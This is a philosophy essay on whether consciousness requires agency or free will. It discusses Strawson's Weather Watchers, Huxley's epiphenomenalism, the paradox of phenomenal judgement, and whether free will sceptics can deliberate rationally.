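On the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Many philosophers explain belief in a similar way, so that part of believing it will rain is being ready to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry. On these views, a creature with no dispositions to act would have no desires and perhaps no beliefs.

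Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept this conclusion about the Weather Watchers' desires. They add that a person cannot want something while thinking that nothing she could do would help bring it about. On this view, a Weather Watcher that understood its situation could not want sun any more than it could want the past to change.

However, people seem to want many things they cannot influence. Spectators want their team to win. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, describes a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted, so part of what she wants is to do nothing herself. Milligan mentions the bereaved, who want someone back though they know nothing can be done. Defenders of the action theory can call these attitudes wishes rather than desires. That fits someone who would like pi to be rational, but it seems a strained description of grief.

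Defenders could also say that the bereaved have the disposition because they would act if they believed it would help. The same reply might extend to the Weather Watchers, who would presumably seek the sun if someone gave them legs and the ability to use them. Strawson rejects this move, because becoming an agent cannot be one of the conditions that trigger a disposition a thing already has. Otherwise, as Milligan observes, a pile of the chemicals that make up a human body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, since it would applaud if it were organised into a person who liked Wagner.

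The philosopher Michael Smith regarded a related distinction, between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one, as a quibble. If Strawson is wrong and the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, because they would act if they had different bodies, they would not be a counterexample to the action theory of desire, and the theory would give no reason to deny that they want sun. They could be conscious whether or not they have such dispositions.

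Another reply is that beliefs and desires are made up of dispositions to think and feel as well as dispositions to act, a view Owens (2014) defends. A Weather Watcher that expected rain would lack only the dispositions to act. It would still be surprised by sunshine and might start to wonder what had happened to the clouds.

The blog post offers a different compromise by comparing desires to forces, which physicists infer from measurable movements. There might be a force that another force always cancelled out, but nobody would have reason to believe in it. Similarly, we can imagine that the Weather Watchers have desires, but we would never have reason to attribute any to them. This seems right about outside observers, but a Weather Watcher that hoped for sun would presumably have its own evidence of that desire.

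Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but turns Strawson's method of imagining creatures against his own theory. If we can imagine creatures that want things without being moved to act, Roughley argues, we can also imagine "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, without minding either way. Roughley concludes that wanting requires the capacity to believe, but not pleasure or action.

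These arguments mostly concern what counts as a desire or a belief. Even if the Weather Watchers had neither, they could still feel cold. To show that they felt nothing, a critic would have to claim that sensations also depend on dispositions to behave. Locked-in patients make that claim hard to accept if the behaviour has to be public. Strawson builds the opposite view into his terms by defining a mental being as one that is capable of experience. He says that in doing so he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument", so the story will not persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition.

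### Creatures whose thoughts merely happen

Suppose that a Weather Watcher cannot act in thought either. It cannot work out a sum, try to remember last winter or decide to stop worrying about frost. Thoughts and feelings still come to it, but it never does anything to produce them. This creature challenges the claim that consciousness requires agency much more directly, since the original Weather Watcher could satisfy that claim through mental action.

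Strawson's later work makes such a creature easier to imagine, because he thinks that we are rather like it. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) argued that most thinking happens to us. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, quotes examples such as wanting coffee and wondering where the filter papers are. Strawson extended the claim to deliberate thinking. Setting your mind to a problem and keeping your attention on it are actions. But then you wait for an answer, and its arrival is no more an action than the flight of a stone after you have thrown it. On this view, deciding and judging are not actions.

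Strawson has two arguments for this. One is that thinking feels passive to him, and the other is that we do not control what comes to mind.

Seli criticizes the first argument on the grounds that a person's beliefs about agency can change how active they feel. In an experiment by Margaret Lynn and colleagues, participants who read essays arguing against free will then showed less "intentional binding", a tendency to perceive the interval between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Many researchers treat intentional binding as an indirect measure of the feeling of control. So Strawson may feel passive because he believes he is, in which case the feeling is not independent evidence for the belief. However, the experiment involved bodily actions, and Seli offers the effect of belief only as a possible explanation of Strawson's experience.

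The same problem affects people who feel that they produce their own thoughts. Seli also describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which two people moved a cursor together, and the experimenters secretly told one of them where to stop it. The other person rated these forced stops as more intentional after hearing the name of the object shortly before the cursor stopped on it. People can therefore feel more control than they have, as well as less, so how thinking feels is weak evidence for either side.

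Strawson's second argument seems to demand too much of an action. Seli considers several things Strawson might mean by control, and thinks the best interpretation is that we do not produce our conclusions directly, but only by doing something else. To divide 1216 by 8, you set yourself the task, the first steps come to mind, and eventually you think of 152. But someone baking bread also relies on yeast to make the dough rise, and baking is still something she does. Seli adds that we lack direct control even over the preparatory acts that Strawson accepts as actions.

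If Seli is right, we are less like the passive Weather Watcher than Strawson believes, but that does not rule out such a creature. Seli accepts that sensations, worries and urges usually feel passive, and that decisions, judgements and mental images sometimes just come to us. A creature could apparently have all of these without doing any thinking of its own.

Strawson's view does not show that the creature is possible, either. The thoughts he describes come to someone who can also concentrate on a problem. O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou claim only that being awake requires the capacity for mental action, which a person may leave unused for long periods. Any particular banknote might be a forgery, but it doesn't follow that all banknotes could be, because there would be no genuine notes to copy. Similarly, each of a person's experiences might have occurred passively even if a wholly passive being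 could have no experiences. Anyone who makes this comparison still has to explain how passive experiences depend on active ones.

One possible objection is that the Weather Watchers would have to act in order to pay attention. They are supposed to be deeply interested in the weather, and it is hard to be interested in something without attending to it. Strawson himself counts maintaining attention as a mental action. If all experience requires attention, and attention is always an action, then a creature that cannot perform mental actions has no experiences.

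Both assumptions are doubtful. Thunder catches your attention whether you want it to or not, and a child absorbed in a film isn't making an effort to watch it. A Weather Watcher without mental action could likewise be fascinated by a storm, but it could not decide to study one corner of the sky. Block's example of the pneumatic drill suggests that some experiences may not require attention, since on his reading you heard the noise before you noticed it.

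The wholly passive Weather Watcher therefore seems coherent. This is a reason to reject the claim that consciousness requires agency by definition, but it is weaker evidence against a constitutive link between the two. People may also imagine a creature that is not wholly passive, by picturing themselves looking around and thinking about the clouds and leaving out only the movements of their bodies.

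### Sartre and the choice of an attitude

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre denied that consciousness and freedom can exist separately. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he argued that a human being is free as soon as it exists, because being conscious already involves being able to stand back from one's situation and give it a meaning. If this were true of all conscious beings, the Weather Watchers would be free too.

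Sartre meant that people are free to choose, not that they can get whatever they want. A prisoner is not always free to leave, but he is free to try to escape. Someone with a disability cannot choose to be rid of it, but on Sartre's view she chooses how to live with it, for instance as a humiliation or as a source of pride. Likewise, a Weather Watcher could resent a month of drizzle, resign itself to it or learn to enjoy it.

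This is plausible if the Weather Watcher can act in thought, because it can then dwell on the drizzle or turn its mind to something else. But if its attitudes come over it as the cold does, it has not chosen them. Sartre also distinguished choosing from merely wishing, because choosing involves beginning to carry out the choice, so a creature that could not begin anything, even in thought, would have only wishes.

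Sartre could reply that whatever attitude the creature has is its choice, since even refusing to choose is a way of choosing. That would make the creature free, but only by weakening the idea of choice until it means little more than having an attitude. Choice in this sense would no longer be the kind of control that makes someone deserve praise or blame. Sartre's examples are also of people who can act, so they can't show that a being that can't act would not be conscious.

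### Free will from integrated information

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, also try to derive free will from the nature of consciousness. They base their argument on integrated information theory, a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The theory begins with features that every experience supposedly has. For example, each experience exists for the subject who has it, and it is a single whole, so you do not see the left and right sides of a room in two separate experiences.

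Tononi and colleagues then look for physical systems with matching features. They assume that to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them. The physical basis of an experience must then be a set of units, such as neurons, that can affect one another and that together have causal power beyond that of the set's separate parts. Many overlapping groups of neurons might meet this condition to some degree, but according to the theory, only the group with the most irreducible power forms the basis of the experience.

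Such a system exists for itself, which Tononi and colleagues regard as the only absolute kind of existence. They also hold that only what exists can cause anything, so when you decide to raise your hand, you cause the movement, not your individual neurons. On their account, a freely willed action involves imagining alternatives, seeing reasons for one of them, deciding, and controlling the action that carries out the decision.

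If this works, it answers the worry that our neurons make our decisions for us. But it depends on an unusual sense of "exist". Most people think individual neurons exist and cause things, and someone who rejects the theory's account of existence has little reason to stop thinking so.

The argument also does not show that every conscious being has free will. Someone with a toothache is conscious even if she is not considering alternatives or deciding anything. The theory makes consciousness depend on the power that units within a system have over one another, and treats everything outside the system as background, so a conscious being does not need muscles or any other way of affecting the world. Tononi has accepted that a brain whose neurons were silent, but still able to fire, could have an experience. The theory therefore supports the possibility of conscious Weather Watchers, including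 passive ones, provided that their brains have the right structure.

### If nobody has free will

We may not need to imagine conscious beings without free will, because we may be such beings ourselves. Whether we are depends partly on what free will requires. In *On the Inevitability of Freedom from the Compatibilist Point of View*, Strawson argues that if acting freely just means acting without certain constraints, then almost all of our actions are free. By this standard even dogs are free agents, so compatibilists who think we are free in some further way have to explain the difference. Many point to our ability to think explicitly about ourselves as facing a choice.

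Strawson thinks that the kind of free will required for moral responsibility is impossible. Strawson (1998), in *Luck Swallows Everything*, sets out the argument in nine steps, which can be shortened to these:

1. You do what you do, in the situation you are in, because of the way you are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in some crucial mental respects.
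3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have intentionally made yourself that way.
4. You could have done this only on the basis of preferences and intentions you already had.
5. You would have to be ultimately responsible for those as well, and so must have intentionally brought them about on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can have made themselves from the beginning in this way, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

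The argument does not assume determinism. If chance helped to form your character, you are no more responsible for the chance events than for your genes. Strawson accepts that people can change. A selfish person may work hard at becoming kinder, but on his view she was lucky to have a character that made her want to change and able to do so. Tononi and colleagues say that our free decisions can change who we become and so increase our responsibility. Strawson would ask what explains the first of those decisions, and whether the person was responsible for whatever explains it.

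Some people reply that the self can choose independently of its character. Your character may incline you to break a promise, but you can still decide to keep it. Strawson answers that this self must also decide as it does because of the way it is, so the same question arises about the self.

The second step is the most disputed. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for acting on their own desires and judgements even though they did not create them. If you were about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake but gave the money to an Oxfam collector out of kindness, people would normally praise you without first asking whether you had made yourself kind. Most of our judgements of responsibility seem to work this way, and the compatibilist can say that the regress begins only because Strawson demands something responsibility does not require.

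Strawson replies that he means a particularly strong kind of responsibility, one that, if we had it, could make it sensible for God to punish some people with torment in hell and reward others with bliss in heaven. The second step is quite persuasive about this kind of responsibility, because it would be unjust to torment someone for ever because of a character they did not choose. It is less persuasive about whether a thief deserves some blame, even if the blame does no good. A person might deserve that much without being responsible for becoming someone who steals.

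If the regress argument is sound, we are conscious but lack free will in the strong sense, so consciousness does not require that kind of free will. This would not show that consciousness can exist without agency, since Strawson agrees that we act and choose. Someone convinced that consciousness requires free will could instead conclude that, since we are conscious, the regress argument must contain a mistake. But they would need a better case for this requirement than Sartre or integrated information theory provides.

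Strawson also offers an explanation of why consciousness and free will seem to belong together. When you stand outside the shop with your ten pounds, you are fully conscious of your situation, know that you can choose and believe that one choice is morally better, and this seems enough to make you completely responsible. He thinks this impression is mistaken, but that it would survive even if you accepted every step of the regress argument.

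## Huxley's conscious automata: feeling that causes nothing

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the English biologist T. H. Huxley argued that there is no evidence that our conscious states affect what we do. On his view, the brain produces both our behaviour and our conscious states, and the conscious states have no effect on the behaviour. When people decide how to spend their last ten pounds, for example, their conscious thoughts do not help to settle the choice, though they usually assume otherwise. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors in the late nineteenth century used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it, and William James seems to have introduced the philosophical term in 1890.

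If Huxley was right, human beings are conscious but have no conscious control. Unlike the Weather Watchers, who feel things but cannot move, the people Huxley describes walk, talk and make plans. It seems to them that their conscious decisions bring all this about, but they are mistaken.

### Frogs, a wounded sergeant and a steam whistle

René Descartes held that animals are machines without any feeling, and Huxley thought that later experiments had made this easier to defend. After an experimenter cuts through a frog's spinal cord, the frog can no longer move its legs voluntarily. But if a little acid touches its skin below the cut, the frog wipes it off with the nearer foot, and if someone holds that foot, it eventually uses the other. Huxley inferred that the frog feels nothing below the cut, because people with similar injuries feel nothing below the injury, although their legs still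 draw up when someone tickles their feet. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain doesn't feed itself and will starve, but if it sits on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs round the edge and settles on the other side.

Huxley's human example was a French sergeant with a fractured skull. Every few weeks he entered a state lasting 15 to 30 hours, in which he did not react to pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water. During one episode he wrote to his general, recommending himself for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, until the sergeant was left with a page that had only his signature on it. He then went through the motions of rereading the letter, and wrote corrections on the otherwise blank page where the faulty words would have been.

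Huxley accepted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Unlike Descartes, he thought animals have feelings, because they have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. But he concluded that an animal's feelings influence its body no more than a steam whistle influences the locomotive, and he saw no reason to think humans are different.

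The frogs and the sergeant suggest that complicated movements can occur without feeling, but not that feeling does nothing when it is present. Block's warning about the wet and dry computers applies here too. *Professor Huxley on Animal Automata*, published in The Spectator in November 1874, also pointed out that the sergeant had lost his awareness and his initiative together, so his initiative may have depended on his awareness.

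The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives a better argument. Muscles contract because nerves stimulate them, and the nerves fire because of other physical events. If every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, and experiences are not physical, there is no movement left for experiences to cause. One reason to think experiences are not physical comes from Frank Jackson, who imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new, so physical science seems to have left something out. Philosophers who think that experiences are brain events reject this reasoning, and can say that experiences cause whatever those brain events cause.

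### Why this is not determinism

Huxley also thought that human actions belong to an unbroken series of causes and effects, but determinism does not imply that consciousness is powerless. Suppose the state of your brain this morning made it inevitable that you would decide at noon to give your ten pounds to charity, and the decision then made you reach for your wallet. The decision was inevitable, but you would not have reached for your wallet without it.

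Epiphenomenalists take the conscious decision out of this chain. They think one brain event causes both the feeling of deciding and the movement of the hand, just as a fall in air pressure lowers the barometer and brings the storm. The barometer falls first, but it does not cause the storm. Epiphenomenalism does not require determinism, because feelings could have no effect even if some brain events happened by chance.

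This threatens free will even as many compatibilists understand it, because our acts would not come from our conscious desires and reasoning. Huxley called a greyhound chasing a hare a free agent, because nothing prevents it from doing what it wants, and he thought people were free in the same sense. But on his view the light from the hare causes both the desire and the chase, so the desire matches what the dog does without producing it. Huxley quoted the eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet, who imagined giving a machine a soul that watches the machine's movements and believes it causes them. The soul's wishes would match the movements but have no control over them.

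A narrower form of epiphenomenalism holds that only experiences such as pains and tastes lack effects, while beliefs and desires still cause action. On this view, the greyhound's desire sends it after the hare, and its feeling of eagerness has no effect. We would then be in much the same position as the robot that behaves like a person but feels nothing. If responsibility depends on recognising and responding to reasons, as Semler argues, we could be responsible for what we do, but our experiences would contribute nothing to our freedom.

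### The experience of acting

Huxley's view conflicts with how acting feels. Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, argues that performing an action has a feel of its own, beyond the accompanying sights, bodily sensations and thoughts. Raising your arm feels different from having someone lift it. Part of the difference is a sense of authorship, of being the one doing it, which does not depend on watching yourself. Another part is a sense of control, which concerns how well the action is going. If you write your name with each hand in turn, you feel like the author both times, but more in control with your better hand.

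Some patients seem to lack the sense of authorship. A woman with anarchic hand syndrome, which results from brain damage, was at dinner when her left hand put leftover fish bones into her mouth and then grabbed her brother's ice cream. She apologised and said the hand had a mind of its own. Jesse Prinz denies that there is any feeling of being in control, though he accepts that there is a feeling of being controlled. If he is right, she had gained a strange feeling rather than lost a normal one. Mylopoulos replies that a mere feeling of passivity cannot explain the variety in ordinary action, such as the difference between writing with one hand and with the other.

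Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, describes another feature of the experience, which he calls the gap. When you consider the reasons for voting for a candidate, you do not feel that they force your decision. Once you have decided, you still have to get yourself to act, and if the action takes a long time, as learning French does, you have to keep making the effort. At each point, what happens next seems to be up to you. Perception is different, because when you look at an object in broad daylight, you cannot choose what to see.

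Searle thinks we cannot make decisions without presupposing the gap, but he does not think that experiencing it shows it is real. If the brain settled every decision in advance, we would be wrong to think that we could have decided otherwise. Our conscious reasoning might still produce our decisions, because Searle regards conscious thoughts as processes in the brain. Epiphenomenalists have to say that we are also wrong to think that consciously deciding makes any difference to what we do. On their view, even if the physical causes left a gap, our conscious decisions could not affect what happened in it.

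Searle also holds that only a conscious being could have free will, because only a conscious being has a sense of alternatives and can make conscious decisions in the gap. But he assumes that a free decision must be conscious. Someone who thinks the robot could be free would say that it can compare alternatives and choose between them without feeling anything.

The writer in The Spectator argued against Huxley from the experience of acting. We often know that we are about to sneeze, but we never think that knowing it makes us sneeze. When we decide to pick up a magazine, though, the decision seems essential to the action. If consciousness causes nothing in either case, why do the two feel so different?

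Epiphenomenalists can reply that different brain processes lie behind the two acts and cause different feelings. In a 2010 experiment that Mylopoulos describes, participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, the researchers flashed another one too briefly for participants to notice. Participants reported more control over the colours when the two arrows had pointed the same way. The feeling of control can therefore depend on processes people don't notice. This helps explain why some acts feel more like our own than others, but it does not show that the feeling has no effects.

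### Choice without effect

Some people who accept this view of consciousness deny that it takes away our freedom. In *Freedom under Naturalistic Dualism*, Macías starts from the view that experience is real and nonphysical but arises from physical systems such as brains. On this account, we do experience choosing, but physical processes determine what we choose and the experience has no effect. Macías defines a person's freedom as the range of possible futures that the person sees as depending on their own actions.

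This range has a physical counterpart. An intelligence that knew everything about the universe except the state of your brain could work out a different future for each state your brain might be in, and these futures would show how much depends on you. Macías adds that predictability does not take away the power to act. If you offered a hundred people poison or food, all of them would choose the food, but they would still be making a choice.

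But a great deal also depends on what happens inside a volcano. Macías counts only conscious beings as free, yet their consciousness has no effect on which future comes about.

The same problem affects what Macías says about responsibility. Macías thinks we are right to condemn someone who does evil because the act reveals an unworthy conscious being, even though the person's consciousness did not cause it. On this view, a man whose brain tumour turned him into a killer is as responsible as one who became violent without any illness. This may explain why both men horrify us, but it abandons the idea that responsibility requires control. If one brain process causes both the killing and the evil intention, the intention is only a sign of what caused the killing, so blaming the conscious person for the killing seems mistaken.

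### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism is that it seems incompatible with knowing our own minds. If a woman says "I am in terrible pain", epiphenomenalists must hold that the pain did not cause her words. It seems she would have said the same thing without the pain, so her words are no evidence that she is in pain. The same goes for everything epiphenomenalists say about experience, including their own theory.

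In 1996 David Chalmers called a version of this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement. A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about experience, such as "I am in pain". Chalmers argued that science should be able to explain in physical or functional terms why we make these judgements, which would make consciousness irrelevant to the explanation. Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, compares the result to a lucky guess. A thirsty man in a desert may believe, out of wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. Even if he is right, his belief is unjustified, whereas it would be justified if he had seen water there before.

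Suppose that Maria stubs her toe and says "I am in pain". Now imagine a duplicate of Maria that is physically identical to her but has no experiences. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, sets out the paradox in eight steps, which in Maria's case are these:

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, Maria could have a duplicate without experiences.
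2. The same brain processes would make both of them say "I am in pain".
3. So the duplicate would have the same belief as Maria, formed in the same way.
4. The duplicate's belief would be false and unjustified.
5. If the duplicate's belief is unjustified, Maria's must be too, because she formed it in the same way.
6. So if epiphenomenalism is true, Maria's belief that she is in pain is unjustified.
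7. But her belief is clearly justified.
8. So epiphenomenalism is false.

Without the premise that Maria's belief is justified, the argument would show only that epiphenomenalism is self-defeating in the same way as Tommy's belief about his day, and epiphenomenalism could still be true. But it is hard to deny that people know when they are in pain, so the argument may show that epiphenomenalism is false.

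William Robinson answers that we can learn of a pain from something the pain didn't cause. In Maria, one brain event causes both the pain and the words, so she would not normally say she was in pain unless she was, and a doctor can rely on what she says. In the same way, we can learn from a falling barometer that a storm is coming.

But the reply assumes that there are laws linking brain events to pains, and Michael Pauen has asked how epiphenomenalists could know this. They would have to rely on their memories of past pains, and they would have the same memories even if the pains had never occurred. Alexander Staudacher replies that we cannot prove that we are not brains in vats either, yet we do not usually conclude that we know nothing about tables and chairs.

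### Whether acquaintance is enough

Chalmers thought a reliable connection could not explain how we can be certain of our own experiences. On his view, Maria's belief is justified because she has the pain. She is directly aware of it, a relation philosophers call acquaintance, and this doesn't require the pain to cause her belief.

Chalmers developed this account of beliefs about experience in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003). On this account, the pain is part of the belief. Someone who can't remember the name of a song may hum a few bars and say "the one that goes like that", using the song to refer to itself. Maung, drawing on Brie Gertler, compares this with quotation. A quoted phrase is part of the sentence that quotes it, and a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. If this is right, Maria's duplicate says the same words but does not share her belief,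 because it has no pain for the belief to contain.

Robert Kirk doubts that epiphenomenalists are entitled to this reply. If Maria's brain also gave off tiny electric currents that mirrored its activity and had no effects, she would know nothing about them. Epiphenomenalists think her pain is also a by-product of her brain, so they have to explain why she is acquainted with the pain but not with the currents.

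Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk treats Maria as purely physical and her pain as something separate from her. Someone who thinks experiences are not physical should say that they are parts of Maria, and that her beliefs consist at least partly of experience. Unlike a current, a pain cannot exist without someone who feels it. On this view the duplicate has no beliefs.

This answers Kirk well, but it separates Maria's belief from what she says. If an experience justifies her belief, that experience has no effect on her speech, and her brain would produce the words "I am in pain" without it. Epiphenomenalists therefore still need Robinson's reply to explain why anyone should trust her words.

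Acquaintance also explains too little of our knowledge. Maria may be acquainted with her present pain, but not with yesterday's pain or the supposed fact that pain has no effects. Yetter-Chappell accepts that the truth of epiphenomenalism does not cause anyone to believe it, and that we still lack a complete account of what replaces causation in such knowledge. Even the view about present experience is disputed. Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that Chalmers cannot sustain the claim that acquaintance alone can make us certain of our experiences.

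The charge of self-defeat is a bigger problem for some parts of epiphenomenalism than for others. The claim that physical causes are enough to move our bodies is not about experience, and scientists can find evidence for it by studying nerves and muscles. The claim that experience is something more than the brain's activity is much more exposed to the charge. Maria's duplicate would defend that claim in exactly the same words as Maria, and if the duplicate were possible, experience would not explain why either of them said those words. Someone who accepts the physical claim but thinks pain is a brain process can say that Maria cried out because it hurt.

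## Choosing between two doors when one is locked

Epiphenomenalists find it hard to explain why anyone should trust what they say about experience. Free will sceptics face a similar charge about deliberation. To deliberate is to weigh up courses of action in order to decide between them, and sceptics do this as often as anyone else. If nobody can deliberate without believing that they are free, sceptics contradict themselves whenever they deliberate.

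### Acting under the idea of freedom

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this thought in the third part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that reason cannot knowingly take its judgements from somewhere else. Suppose you conclude that you need not repay a loan, then realise that you think so only because you are in a bad mood. You can no longer regard the conclusion as your judgement about the loan, because it now looks like an impulse. *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?* (Elzein and Pernu, 2019) quotes Kant's conclusion that reason must regard itself as "the author of its principles", and that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom". Others have made similar arguments about justified belief, but Kant is writing here about action.

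Kant added that a being that can act only under this idea is, for that reason, "free from a practical point of view". He meant that the moral laws that would bind a free being also bind a being that has to think of itself as free. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's moral philosophy, acting under the idea of freedom does not require believing that one is free, since Kant thought determinists are as free as anyone else. A determinist can deny free will in theory and still reason about the loan as though the conclusion were up to her.

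Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, uses Kant's other works to explain what Kant thought people could and could not establish about their freedom. Kant believed that moral responsibility requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin an action without earlier causes determining it. He also believed that earlier causes determine every event in nature, including human actions. To reconcile the two, he distinguished things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. An action that appears to be the effect of earlier causes might also originate from the self as it is in itself.

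Kant claimed only that this idea contains no contradiction and does not conflict with what we know about nature. He denied that we can know we have such freedom, or even know that it is really possible. Pereboom compares the idea to the claim that water is an element. That claim contains no contradiction, yet water could not have been an element, and people had to investigate water to find this out. Kant thought nobody could investigate the self as it is in itself.

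Kant justifies the belief that we are free on practical grounds, because we need it to think of ourselves as having moral obligations and being responsible for what we do. Holding a belief on these grounds means setting one's doubts aside and letting it guide one's conduct. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) Kant seems to go further, saying that the moral law is given to us as a fact and that our freedom follows from it. But Pereboom thinks that even there Kant treats freedom as something we may presuppose when we make moral judgements, not something we know.

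Pereboom doubts that practical reasons of this kind can justify blame. Kant thought an island society about to disband should first execute a murderer, simply because he deserves it. Pereboom imagines the murderer protesting that earlier causes determined his crime. The islanders would have to answer that they have no evidence he was free, but need to believe it in order to punish him. Adopting a belief without evidence may be harmless when you need it to make your own decisions, but hurting another person requires better grounds.

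### Van Inwagen's doors

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has defended a more direct claim, that people can deliberate only if they believe they can do each of the things they are considering. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) quotes his 1983 example. You are in a room with two doors. You believe that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but you have no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks you to imagine deliberating about which door to leave by, and he thinks you will find that you can't.

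Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, compares this with an earlier example from Richard Taylor. A soldier knows that his superiors have posted the day's order about carrying weapons and that they strictly enforce it, but he doesn't know what it says. He can wonder whether he will be armed today, but he can't deliberate about whether to arm himself.

The philosopher Dana Nelkin points out that the person in the room can still deliberate about which door to try to open, or which handle to jiggle. But if they believe that one door is locked, they can't deliberate about which door to open.

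In van Inwagen (2009), *The Powers of Rational Beings*, there is only one door. While you are thinking about whether to leave, you hear a click that may have been someone locking it. You don't believe that the door is locked, but you no longer believe that you can leave. Van Inwagen thinks that you therefore can't keep trying to decide whether to leave. You can only decide whether to get up and try the door, or whether to leave if it turns out to be unlocked.

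If someone really believed that only one course of action was ever open to her, every decision would be like the choice between the two doors. She would think that all her options but one were closed, without knowing which one was open. Van Inwagen thinks she could never try to decide anything, so she would starve in the wild and would probably need to live in an institution in a civilised society.

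People who deny free will obviously do not live like this. Van Inwagen suspects that they misdescribe their own beliefs. If they do believe that nobody is free, he thinks they may also believe the opposite, because people can reject free will as a theory and still believe in it in everyday life.

But the example of the click does not show that deliberators must believe each option is possible. *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) describes James, who is choosing between two streets on his way to work. He has no particular belief about whether either street is blocked. He assumes that both are open and chooses one, which is not irrational. Karen Nielsen gives an example based on the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was trapped under a boulder in Utah. Someone who could survive only by cutting off his hand might doubt that he could do it, but it would be irrational for him not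 to consider it.

Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation accepted his requirement. Neil Levy rejects it in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*. The examples of James and the climber suggest a weaker rule, that you must not believe any of your options is impossible. This rule still explains why you can't choose between the two doors. It still threatens the sceptic if she believes all but one of her options are impossible.

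### Whether deliberating makes a difference

Pereboom is a free will sceptic himself and thinks that sceptics can deliberate without contradiction. He proposes two conditions for deliberating rationally, which Caruso defends:

- **Openness:** you are not certain that you will take a given option or that you won't, and you don't believe that taking it conflicts with anything you regard as settled.
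- **Efficacy:** you believe that if your deliberation led you to judge an option best, then under normal conditions you would take it as a result.

The openness condition does not explain what is wrong in the room with two doors, because you satisfy it. You don't know which door you will leave by, and leaving by either is consistent with everything you know. You don't satisfy the efficacy condition, because you believe that one of the doors is locked and so can't believe that you would get out through whichever door you judged best.

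A determinist choosing what to wear can satisfy both conditions. Caruso, who believes that earlier causes determine everything he does, describes deciding what to wear one morning. He thought about the weather, what he would be doing and whom he might see. He didn't know in advance which shirt he would pick, and he could believe that he would wear whichever one he judged best. If determinism is true, he was only ever going to wear one shirt, but the others stayed in the wardrobe because of how his deliberation went. A locked door stays locked whatever you conclude, which seems to be why deliberating about which door to leave by is futile when one is locked.

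Nelkin's version of the efficacy condition makes the same point in terms of explanation. When you read a lunch menu, you can believe that your deliberation will explain why you order an appetizer rather than a salad. But in the room with two doors, the lock would explain why you left by one door rather than the other.

Caruso also argues, more briefly, that he deliberated rationally that morning while believing in determinism, so it must be possible to do both. He is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it. This will not persuade his opponents, who can agree that he deliberated but argue that he did so irrationally because his beliefs were inconsistent. The two conditions are more useful because they explain how his beliefs could be consistent.

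The efficacy condition may be slightly too strong. James has no view about whether the streets are blocked, so he doesn't believe that whichever one he chooses will get him to work. Chevarie-Cossette suggests the same repair as before, requiring only that deliberators not believe their decision would be ineffective, and this still excludes the two-door case.

Other critics think that the conditions leave something out. David Widerker argued in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) that Pereboom cannot explain why deliberating is irrational in some cases but supposedly acceptable in others. Cohen offers a counterexample. Betty can press a left-hand button to receive $1,000, which would help with her debts, or a right-hand button to send the money to Oxfam. She doesn't know which she will press, but she believes that whichever it is, someone will have manipulated her in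 a way that settles what she does. Cohen thinks that Betty satisfies Pereboom's conditions but still cannot deliberate rationally, and that her situation does not differ in any relevant way from that of an ordinary person who believes in determinism.

Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate rationally. This is right if the manipulation works through her reasoning, because she would still need to compare her debts with the needs of poorer people, and the comparison would affect which button she pressed. If she believed that the manipulator would make her press the left button whatever she concluded, deliberating would be pointless, but then she would no longer satisfy the efficacy condition. Betty may well feel that the choice is not really hers. That is a reason to doubt that she is responsible for it, but not that she can make it rationally.

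### A sceptic who makes a promise

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that some sceptics are still irrational, because people make decisions and promises so that they can plan and coordinate with others. Nobody could plan around a promise like "I can't help you, but I promise I will." So it is irrational to decide to do something while believing that one can't do it.

In Chevarie-Cossette's example, Skye is a leeway sceptic, someone who thinks that people never have more than one real option. She is deciding whether to go for a run or a swim, and believes that she can't do one of them, though she doesn't know which. If she decides to run, she is deciding to do something she thinks she may well be unable to do. The problem usually lasts only a moment, because once she has decided, she predicts that she will run and infers that she can.

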